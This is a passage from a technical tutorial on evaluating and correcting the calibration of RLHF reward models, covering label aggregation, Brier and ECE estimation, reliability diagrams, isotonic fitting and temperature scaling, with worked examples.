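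A larger reward model can also stand in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a fixed "gold" reward model supplied the labels. It can score any number of answers at little cost, including the strange ones that a heavily optimized policy produces. Li and colleagues used a general language model instead. Because most existing datasets have too few annotators per pair, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote ten times on each test pair with randomly sampled personas. Agreement with such labels shows that the reward model is calibrated to the stand-in. This applies to people only to the extent that the stand-in's preferences are split in the same proportions as theirs, and the reward model and the stand-in may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data.

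### Why an accurate model can look underconfident

Suppose that in every pair of answers in some set, 70 percent of people prefer the first answer, and a reward model gives that answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred. The model is exactly right, but the share of pairs in which the first answer is labeled as preferred depends on how the test set turns people's opinions into labels.

| Label | Rate at which the first answer "wins" | Apparent error |
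|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.70 | 0 |
| Majority of three votes | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Majority of five votes | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Three votes, keeping only unanimous pairs | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Curated, with the more popular answer counted as right | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With three votes, for example, the first answer gets all three with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so it wins the majority with probability 0.784. If only unanimous pairs are kept, the remaining cases are three votes for the first answer, with probability 0.343, and three for the second, with probability 0.027. In every row below the first, the model appears underconfident, but all of the error comes from the labels.

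Correcting this apparent fault would do harm. To bring the model close to the curated labels, a developer might rescale its scores so that a predicted probability of 0.7 becomes 0.99. That multiplies the score differences by more than five, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by the same factor.

Such filters are easy to overlook. Stiennon and colleagues selected their reward models on a validation set that contained only labels in which annotators had expressed high confidence. The original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, excluded samples with high disagreement (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Diverging Preferences*).

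Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2. They turned each reward model's four scores into probabilities of being the best answer, sorted these into ten bins, and compared each bin's probabilities with how often its answers were the curated one. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. A low ECE on this test means that a model's confidence matches its success rate on clear-cut questions, but it isn't evidence about contested ones. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four, but Plackett–Luce probabilities for a Bradley–Terry reward model require exponentiating the scores first. If the code followed the printed formula, the ECE values do not describe the models' actual probabilities.

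One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, allows for several good answers, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two sets is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Thies and colleagues had to leave this part out because its prompts have no single best answer. Ties doesn't test calibration, since doubling all the scores would not change the result.

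### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When a reward model is scored against single votes, annotator disagreement keeps its Brier score above zero even if the model is perfect, as in the earlier example of pairs that split 70 to 30. The more often annotators agree, the closer a perfect model's score gets to zero.

Let q be the share of the population that prefers the first answer in a given pair, and draw two annotators independently. Both choose the first answer with probability q² and both choose the second with probability (1 − q)², so they agree with probability

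q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

The best possible prediction for this pair is q itself, and its expected squared error on one vote is the variance of the outcomes, q(1 − q). This is half the probability that the two annotators disagree. Averaging over all pairs and writing A for the overall agreement rate gives

lowest possible Brier score = (1 − A)/2

highest possible resolution = 0.25 − (1 − A)/2

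The second line follows from Murphy's decomposition. A model that predicts each pair's q has a reliability term of zero, and the uncertainty is 0.25 when the order is random. No other model can have a higher resolution, because grouping pairs only averages their values of q.

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates. The one that papers often quote, 66.9 percent, is for summaries of news articles, a domain their reward models were not trained on.

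| Who compared what | Agreement | Lowest Brier score | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers, news summaries | 66.9% | 0.166 | 0.085 |
| Labelers, Reddit summaries used for training | 72% | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| Researchers, hardest Reddit comparisons | about 65% | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Researchers, easiest Reddit comparisons | about 80% | 0.100 | 0.150 |

Model A from the earlier example, with a resolution of 0.042, would have half of the resolution attainable on the news summaries. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from the same trained policy. Best-of-N chooses among answers of this kind, so people's votes limit resolution most on the comparisons the reward model is used to make.

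The agreement rate between labelers determines the best possible Brier score but not the best possible accuracy. A rate of 66.9 percent could mean that every pair splits about 79 to 21, so a perfect model would be right on 79 percent of votes. It could also mean that about a third of the pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly, so no model could exceed 66.9 percent. The larger of the two reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tested on news summaries agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as a single labeler would, but it may have been well short of the best possible accuracy.

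A result better than the ceiling suggests a problem with the evaluation. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, puts the average rater's accuracy at 74.1 percent and treats model accuracy above 78 percent as a probable sign of leaked validation data or misaligned labels. The estimated ceiling can also be wrong. Replacing q with the observed share of n votes multiplies q(1 − q) by 1 − 1/n on average, so with four votes the estimate of the lowest possible Brier score is a quarter too low. Estimating the ceiling from how often two different annotators agree avoids this bias. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and the other for scoring the model.

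The derivation assumes that annotators are a random sample from one population and vote independently. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest, so their figures describe that workforce, not readers in general. When the researchers discussed comparisons among themselves, agreement rose to about 95 percent. The formula doesn't apply to those votes because they were no longer independent, but the rise suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights or different readings of the task rather than lasting differences in taste.

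The ceiling also applies only to a model that isn't told who is judging. If half the population always prefers the shorter answer and the other half the longer one, agreement is 50 percent and the best Brier score is 0.25. A model given each judge's group could score zero. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models against individual users' preferences for this reason. Its ranking of reward models matched their best-of-N performance better than the rankings from two other personalized benchmarks, but the rank correlation was only 0.26, against 0.09 for the others.

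### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but annotators often have no preference. If 50 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, 20 prefer the second and 30 call it a tie, the preference rate for the first answer is 0.71 without the ties and 0.65 if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer. Dropping ties moves observed rates away from one half, which makes a model look less confident than it should be, and raises the apparent agreement. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent, so the Brier scores in the table are too low for a test set that includes ties.

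Counting a tie as half a vote for each response is the better default, assuming that an indifferent person who had to choose would choose at random. Each tie becomes two entries of half weight, one with y = 1 and one with y = 0, which keeps the uncertainty term at 0.25. Recording a tie as a single entry with y = ½ gives the same ECE but lowers each tie's contribution to the Brier score by 0.25, which makes datasets with many ties look easy. In the agreement rate, a pair of votes that includes a tie counts as half an agreement. Dropping ties is still legitimate if the report states that the probabilities apply only to people who have a preference.

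### Reproducing the split in a divided population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, uses the split itself as the target. In the ensembles described earlier, each reward model's vote has a weight. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between its weighted vote and the true share q is at most ε on average.

An ensemble of reward models can match splits in people's preferences that no single set of scores can. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single Bradley–Terry reward model fits these splits best by giving all three answers equal scores, which makes the predicted probability one half for every pair. An ensemble of three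 reward models, one for each group, can reproduce the splits.

The ensemble can be small, however large the population. If it consists of the preferences of k annotators drawn at random, its expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators are enough for an error of 0.01. This proves that a small ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known.

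They therefore build the ensemble step by step. The first reward model learns to predict the vote shares. Each later one learns to predict the ensemble's remaining error, and they refit all the weights after each addition. Many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares, so the shares alone cannot identify the groups behind them, and the individual reward models need not correspond to real groups of people.

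The tests used four datasets. Three have human votes: MultiPref, with 9,413 pairs and four annotators each; HelpSteer2, with 21,000 pairs and 3.5 annotators on average; and 3,217 pairs of Reddit summaries, with about 7.6 annotators. The fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten model-based scores per pair. The average majority ranged from 63 percent on MultiPref to 84 percent on the Reddit summaries. The small ensembles beat the bound for a single model that always sides with the majority, which is 0.3², or 0.09, on a pair that splits 70 to 30. The reward models also ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts differently, so they were not copies of one another. The study used these rankings instead of training a policy on each reward model, so it does not show how faithfully trained policies would reflect the splits.

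These errors include noise from the small number of annotators. With n annotators per pair, even a perfect ensemble has an average squared error of (1 − A)/(2n) against the observed shares. For 72 percent agreement and four annotators, this is 0.035. With one annotator, it equals the lowest Brier score derived above. Errors from datasets with different numbers of annotators per pair are comparable only after subtracting this term.

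### When a split or a majority is the wrong target

Annotators often disagree, and the reasons matter when choosing whose preferences to use as the target. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They examined samples of these pairs by hand and concluded that individual taste or an ambiguous prompt was a factor in over 75 percent of them. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the answers were a factor in 14 percent and 24 percent, respectively.

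If a third of annotators miss a false statement, a probability of 0.67 for the accurate answer is calibrated to their votes but too low, so verified correctness is the better target. For differences of taste, a majority label overstates agreement by recording a 51 to 49 split as certainty. Existing reward models already tend to overstate agreement. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading model at the time, gave the answer it favoured an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed and 0.76 when most called the pair a tie.

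Halpern and colleagues concede that a policy perhaps should not mirror the population at all on highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that neutral wording can hide its own bias. Their objection is more to acting on a split in preferences than to predicting it. A developer who wants neutral answers on contested questions must first recognize which questions are contested. A predicted probability close to 0.5 helps with that only if the reward model has learned from divided votes and passed a check against them.

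In ordinary use, however, developers optimize the policy directly against the scores, and even accurate scores do not preserve the split. Take two answers that the reference policy produces equally often and that divide people 60 to 40. With a β of 1, the ideal policy produces them 60 to 40. With a β of 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and best-of-N picks the more popular answer whenever both are among the samples. Calibration to a divided population therefore supports claims only about the reward model's predictions. A developer who wants the policy's answers to reflect the division needs a weaker optimizer or several policies.

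Most test sets mix questions that have a right answer with questions of taste. It is reasonable to label the first kind by correctness and the second by votes, as long as the two sets of results are kept separate. Opposite errors could cancel in a pooled figure, as they did for code and fiction.

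## Measuring calibration on a held-out test set

After choosing a kind of label, a developer needs only labelled pairs, the reward model's scores and simple arithmetic to check calibration. But the result can depend as much on how the developer prepares the pairs and summarizes the errors as on the reward model itself.

### Preparing the pairs

The test set should contain only prompts that weren't used to train the reward model, choose its final version, or fit a correction. Holding out individual pairs is not enough, because many datasets have several answers to each prompt. For example, four answers make six pairs. If four of those pairs are used for training and two for testing, the reward model has already learned from people's judgments of the same answers, and its probabilities will look better than they would on new prompts.

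Pairs from one prompt carry less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts. If the reward model overrates an answer, it tends to overstate the probability that the answer is preferred in every pair containing that answer, so the errors are correlated. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the sampling variance of the average error is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pairs. For six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so 6,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 3,000 independent pairs.

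The next step is to randomize the order of the two answers, because many preference datasets always list the preferred one first. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) explains that if that order is kept, every prediction above 0.5 is correct and every prediction below it is wrong. The observed accuracy is then 1 in every bin above 0.5 and 0 in every bin below, so ECE can be zero only if every prediction is 0 or 1.

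This mistake rewards overconfidence. Model A from the earlier example gives its favoured answer 0.9 on 40 percent of pairs and 0.6 on the rest. With the preferred answer always first, its ECE would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. The recalibrated version, which gives 0.8 instead of 0.9, would score worse, at 0.32, even though it has no calibration error. A third model that was certain about every pair would score zero, even if it was wrong on a third of them.

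Shen and colleagues address this problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with an outcome of 1 when the preferred answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. An earlier approach took the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and compared it with accuracy. Both methods give the same overall ECE, but with double entry the predicted probabilities can range from 0 to 1 instead of only from 0.5 to 1. The two entries are still one observation, so a standard error for the Brier score that treats 1,000 pairs as 2,000 independent entries is too small by a factor of √2.

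The preference probabilities should come from the raw scores, because some training pipelines divide the scores by their standard deviation before reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities. Reward models trained on an objective other than Bradley–Terry need a different formula, and for some, the score difference has no natural interpretation as a probability.

### Drawing the reliability diagram

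A reliability diagram groups the entries by predicted probability into bins, traditionally ten. For each bin, it plots the share of entries in which people preferred the first answer against the average prediction. A histogram underneath shows how many entries each bin holds. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration. In the right half of the diagram, the model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. When every pair is entered in both orders, the left half is the right half rotated 180 degrees.

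No real diagram lies exactly on the diagonal, because each point is an average of a limited number of outcomes. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which show how far the points would stray if the predictions were right. The method is a simulation:

1. Keep the model's predictions and discard the real outcomes.
2. Draw a new outcome for each pair, with the first answer winning with exactly the predicted probability. Give the mirrored entry the opposite outcome.
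3. Compute the rate in each bin.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or so, and mark the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the rates in each bin.

If a reward model is well calibrated, then in a bin of 100 pairs with predictions near 0.75, the fraction of pairs in which people prefer the response the model favors will usually fall between about 0.68 and 0.82. With only 20 pairs, the range widens to about 0.6 to 0.9, so the observed fraction is weak evidence about the model's calibration.

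One point outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration. Ten bins with mirrored entries contain five independent points, and even a perfectly calibrated model has a 41 percent chance that at least one of them falls outside its 90 percent bar. An overall test avoids this problem by comparing the ECE, or another summary of the errors, for the real data with its value for each simulated dataset. If 30 of 1,000 simulated values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.03. On a very large test set, however, the test will reject almost any reward model. With 100,000 pairs, it can easily detect an error of 0.01, which may be too small to matter.

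At that point the size of the error matters more than whether there is one, and a confidence band shows the size better than a consistency band does. A confidence band lies around the estimated curve and shows which true curves are compatible with the data, while a consistency band lies around the diagonal and is computed by assuming that the model is calibrated. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows both for the same forecasts.

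This method is sensitive to the choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equally wide bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are often better, since equally wide ones can have only a handful of cases at the extremes. But bins with equal numbers can also be unstable when many forecasts share a value at the edge of a bin.

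### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace fixed bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. They call the approach CORP, an abbreviation that stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm is short enough to run by hand. Take three pairs on which a reward model gives its favoured answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and suppose that people agree with it on the first and third but not on the second. Entering each pair in both orders gives six entries:

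| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The algorithm goes through the outcomes from left to right. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and sets both to their average, continuing until no value is higher than the next. Here the 1 at 0.3 is higher than the 0 at 0.4, so both become 0.5. The same happens at 0.6 and 0.7. Each run of equal values serves as a bin, so nobody has to choose the number of bins or their edges.

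The fitted values are also the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's version of the decomposition. The Brier score is 0.22 for the original predictions, 0.167 for the fitted values, and 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5. Miscalibration, the CORP counterpart of the reliability term, is 0.22 − 0.167 = 0.053. Discrimination, the counterpart of resolution, is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the constant prediction's score, or 0.053 − 0.083 + 0.25 = 0.22. Murphy's formula is exact only if all the predictions in each bin are identical, which is seldom true of a reward model's probabilities. The CORP version is exact for any set of predictions, and its miscalibration and discrimination terms can't be negative.

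The rain forecasts show why it is useful to separate miscalibration from discrimination. In Niamey, the European weather centre's ensemble system, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its forecasts contained useful information, with a discrimination of 0.044, but their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed it. A statistical model based only on past data scored 0.206, with a discrimination of 0.056 and a miscalibration of 0.017.

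In simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or adaptive bins at every sample size, except that a very small number of bins did slightly better when the true curve was almost flat. CORP doesn't remove sampling noise, though. Three pairs are far too few to show that a model is miscalibrated, but the example still gave a miscalibration of 0.053. Applying the isotonic fit to each dataset simulated for the consistency bars shows how much miscalibration arises by chance, which is the right comparison for the measured value.

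Assuming that the curve never goes down helps detect reversed scores, which Murphy's resolution cannot detect. If a software bug reversed a reward model's scores, the isotonic fit would merge all the entries into a single value of 0.5, and the discrimination would drop to zero. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that any violation of the assumption appears as a horizontal segment, which is a sign of poor calibration.

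CORP flattens any fall in the calibration curve, which can hide a real problem in a reward model. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practitioners usually dismiss such a fall as an artifact, but the preference rate may really fall at the top end if the model gives its highest scores to answers with some accidental feature, such as repeated tokens. Ordinary bins can show the fall, so they are worth plotting beside the CORP curve.

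The R package *reliabilitydiag* (Dimitriadis and Jordan, 2022) implements the method. By default, it simulates the consistency bands for up to 1,000 cases and usually switches to a large-sample formula beyond a few thousand. Both approaches assume that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable. When a test set has several pairs per prompt, which can violate this assumption, the simplest remedy is to compute the bands from one randomly chosen pair per prompt.

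### Comparing two reward models

A comparison of reward models should use both the Brier score and the log-loss. Both penalize a model that is calibrated but uninformative, but they treat extreme errors differently. A wrong prediction can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, while its log-loss has no upper limit. If the rejected answer outscores the preferred one by 12 points, that pair adds about 12 to the total log-loss, or 0.012 to the average over 1,000 pairs, which is more than twice the gap in log-loss between Models A and B in the earlier example. When the two scores rank the models differently, a few very confident mistakes are a likely reason.

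The bootstrap tests whether the difference between two models' squared errors is larger than chance would produce. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it. For each prompt, the procedure adds up the difference between the two models' squared errors over all the prompt's pairs. It then draws as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and computes the average difference per pair. After several thousand repetitions of the draw, the middle 95 percent of the averages form a confidence interval. Drawing whole prompts keeps related pairs together, and using the same draw for both models removes the variation that comes from some pairs being harder than others.

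Models A and B have Brier scores that differ by 0.0056, and detecting a difference this small takes a lot of data. If the two models always favour the same answer, the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.127 across pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.004, and a typical 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.014 to 0.002, which includes zero. An 80 percent chance of detecting that A is better would require about 4,000 pairs. Testing the models on separate sets would require almost five times as many pairs for each model.

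The same resampling intervals are unreliable for ECE. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the original dataset, and noise raises ECE, so the resampled values are too high on average.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Because ECE averages absolute gaps, chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Take a bin with n pairs, all with a true preference rate of p, and a model that predicts p exactly. The observed rate is approximately normal around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. So the expected gap in the bin is

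√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, n is 100. The expected gap is 0.040 for predictions near 0.5, 0.035 near 0.75 and 0.017 near 0.95. The ECE is the average of these gaps, so a perfectly calibrated reward model will score between about 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how confident it is. For probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average works out at about 0.31 times the square root of the number of bins divided by the number of pairs:

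| Test pairs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

These figures assume that each pair appears once, in random order. Entering every pair in both orders doubles the number of distinct pairs in each bin and divides the figures by √2. With ten bins, the same model on the same 1,000 pairs would then score 0.022 instead of 0.031.

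Noise affects measured ECE most when a model is well calibrated. If the true gap in a bin is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.04, noise sometimes increases the measured gap and sometimes reduces it, so the average is still almost exactly 0.1. The measured ECE of a clearly miscalibrated model is therefore roughly right, but the ranking of well-calibrated models may depend mostly on luck.

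### Bins, corrections and cancelled errors

Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6 in half the comparisons and 0.9 in the other half, while the true rates are 0.7 and 0.8. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the average prediction and the average rate are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. With bins narrow enough to separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.1.

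*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured both effects on simulated datasets whose true calibration error was known. The binned ECE was too high in some cases and too low in others, and adding bins did not always help. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size, so the usual ten bins suit some test sets and not others. A developer who reports an ECE should at least show that the conclusion holds with five bins and with twenty.

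Noise is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. On average, the squared gap in a bin exceeds the true squared error by the variance of the observed rate, which the data can estimate. Subtracting it gives a debiased reliability term:

Σ w · [(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of pairs in the bin. For a calibrated model, the result is close to zero on average and often slightly negative. Negative values should be kept, because rounding them up to zero would bring back the bias. To correct ECE itself, some people subtract the average ECE of the simulated datasets. This works if the model is nearly calibrated but overcorrects if it isn't, because noise adds little bias to ECE when the calibration errors are large.

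Some methods, such as CORP's miscalibration term, use no bins. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) describes another, which sorts the cases by predicted probability and plots a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases. The slope over any stretch of the curve is the average error there, so a calibrated model's curve stays near zero. If each pair's favoured answer comes first, Model A's curve is flat over the 60 percent of pairs where it is calibrated, then falls to −0.04 over the pairs where it is overconfident. For 1,000 pairs, chance would typically move the end point by about 0.013 in either direction, so the fall is about three times the typical noise.

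None of these estimators detects errors that cancel between domains, like the opposite errors of 0.15 on code and fiction in the earlier example, so a developer has to check each domain separately. This takes more data, because 1,000 pairs spread over five domains leave only 200 for each, and the ECE from noise alone rises to about 0.07 with ten bins.

With so few pairs, a simpler measure is more useful, namely the model's average confidence in its favoured answer minus its accuracy, computed for each domain. The difference is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. On 200 pairs with a confidence of 0.7, its standard error is 0.032, so the errors of 0.15 in the example would be easy to detect. Detecting an error of 0.05 at two standard errors would take more than 300 pairs per domain. Testing 20 domains at the usual 5 percent level also produces one false alarm on average,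 even if the model is calibrated in all of them.

### How bad labels can lower calibration error

Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a lower ECE is not always an improvement. In four public preference datasets, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the corrupted data. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the models still kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs.

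Flipping 30 percent of the training labels lowered a 7-billion-parameter reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.183 to 0.086 and moved its predicted probabilities toward 0.5. The model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of curated pairs.

The log-loss explains the movement. If a share f of the labels is flipped at random and people prefer the first answer at a rate q, the rate in the training data becomes

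f + (1 − 2f)q

When 30 percent of labels are flipped (f = 0.3), a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.66, and a true rate of 0.1 becomes 0.34. A model that fits the flipped data perfectly will therefore be underconfident on clean labels. But if training on clean labels would have made the model very overconfident, the flipped labels can reduce its calibration error. For example, a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.97 and is right 75 percent of the time is overconfident by 0.22. The formula would lower 0.97 to about 0.69, which would make the model underconfident by 0.06.

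The shrinkage adds no information about which answer people prefer. In the ideal case, every ranking stays the same, and so does the resolution. In practice, the flipped labels also reduce accuracy somewhat. Flipping half of the labels would produce the constant 0.5 model described earlier, which would have the best calibration. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend reporting calibration error for new datasets, which is reasonable only if accuracy or resolution is reported too.

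The same shrinkage would make Model A's calibration worse. Its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would become 0.66 and 0.54, and its ECE would rise from 0.04 to 0.092. So the experiment mainly shows that the original reward model was overconfident on RewardBench. A developer can correct overconfidence after training by rescaling the scores, without corrupting any labels.

### Recent figures side by side

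Two papers from 2026 report low calibration errors for new kinds of reward model. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using the user's next message as a sign of how satisfied the user was. They report an ECE of 2.76 percent, against 8.81 percent for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, which predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. Its best-calibrated version has an ECE of 5.18 percent, against 26.72 percent for the baseline. The 2.76 and 5.18 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that WildReward is about twice as well calibrated as OPRM.

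| | WildReward | OPRM | UltraFeedback model, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 2.76% | 5.18% | 18.3% |
| Test data | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | RewardBench | RewardBench |
| What the model predicts | Which of two answers is better | Apparently the quality tier of one answer | Which of two answers is better |
| Labels | Curated | Tiers checked by GPT-4o and people | Curated |
| Correction fitted first | Platt scaling, on half of the data | None described | None described |
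| Sample size given with the figure | No | No | No |

The WildReward figure is for a corrected model. Its scores run from 1 to 4, and training did not fit the difference between two scores to a preference probability. Peng and colleagues therefore applied Platt scaling, a correction with two fitted numbers that the next section explains. They fitted it on half of the pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. The split is sound, but the result is little evidence about the raw scores. If the score margin were unrelated to accuracy, the correction's constant would let the fit assign every pair the model's average accuracy, and the ECE would still be close to zero apart from noise.

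The paper also leaves unclear how it handled the order of the answers. It describes the margin as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Taken literally, this is positive exactly when the model is right, so the fitted correction could push the ECE almost to zero for any reward model. ArmoRM's 8.81 percent suggests that the paper used the margin's absolute value, which would avoid this problem. Because of sampling noise, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 2.8 percent on 1,300 pairs with ten equally filled bins, so the reported figure may be as low as the test can measure.

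Peng and colleagues give better evidence that the margins are informative. WildReward ranks 77 or 78 percent of these pairs correctly, depending on the size of the model. When they kept only the pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of them, accuracy rose to 87 percent, so it must be close to 70 percent on the other half. No choice of bins or correction could have created this difference between high-margin and low-margin pairs.

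OPRM's calibration error of 5.18 percent probably concerns quality tiers rather than pairs. The paper groups the nine ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares the model's confidence with the verified tier in ten bins. Plain OPRM picks the better answer on RewardBench 91.3 percent of the time, and the version with extra training on quality tiers does so 88.9 percent of the time. The accuracies listed beside the calibration errors are different, at 81.0 and 90.9 percent for the same two models, which supports this reading. The 5.18 percent is for the version trained on tiers, so that model was trained on the same task used to measure its calibration. Plain OPRM's error was 10.62 percent.

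The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, is a general language model with an accuracy of 69.6 percent. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which would be 96.3 percent for the baseline and 96.1 percent for the best version of OPRM. On this assumption, the two models are about equally confident, and nearly all of the fall in ECE comes from a real gain in accuracy rather than from learning when to be unsure.

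The ECE values that Thies and colleagues computed on RewardBench 2 don't fit into the table either, because they are for choosing the best of four answers. All of these test sets use curated labels, which make a model that accurately predicts people's votes look underconfident. A fair comparison would use every model's raw scores on the same pairs, with the same labels and bins, and report Brier scores with intervals from a bootstrap over prompts.

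## Correcting a miscalibrated reward model, and what the correction leaves unchanged

A developer can usually correct an overconfident reward model without retraining it, by using labelled pairs held out from training to map each score difference to a better probability. Large networks tend to be overconfident, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why for image and text classifiers. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still lower the log-loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent, but the network's probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by log-loss.

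### Three corrections and one fit

Temperature scaling divides every score difference by a positive constant, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. This is the same as multiplying all scores by a = 1/temperature, and when a is below 1, every probability moves toward one half. Platt scaling also adds a constant b, the intercept, so the probability for a difference d becomes sigmoid(a·d + b). Isotonic regression, the method also used for the CORP diagram, fits a step function that never decreases.

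Some scores need a temperature to give sensible probabilities. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) adapts language models to individual users with scores that never differ by more than 1, so without a temperature no preference probability could exceed 0.73. The data determine only the ratio of the score scale to the temperature, so the method fixes the scale and fits the temperature.

The usual choice of a minimizes the log-loss on held-out pairs. Model A from the earlier example gives its favoured answer 0.9 on 40 percent of pairs, where it is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.6 on the rest, where it is right 60 percent of the time. The score differences behind these probabilities are 2.20 and 0.41. Setting the slope of the log-loss to zero gives

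0.4 × 2.20 × (sigmoid(2.20a) − 0.8) + 0.6 × 0.41 × (sigmoid(0.41a) − 0.6) = 0

The solution is a = 0.66, a temperature of about 1.5.

| | Confident pairs | Doubtful pairs | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.2120 | 0.622 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.024 | 0.2087 | 0.605 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2080 | 0.604 |

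No single value of a can correct both groups. The equation weights each error by the score difference, so the fit nearly corrects the confident pairs and makes the doubtful ones slightly underconfident. Other criteria give other compromises; for example, choosing a so that average confidence equals accuracy gives about 0.75. Isotonic regression corrects both groups, but only because the example treats the true rates as known. With few pairs, its estimates can be badly wrong at the extremes. In the six-entry example of the previous section, it assigned probabilities of 0 and 1 based on a single pair, and one contrary vote on a new pair would make the log-loss infinite.

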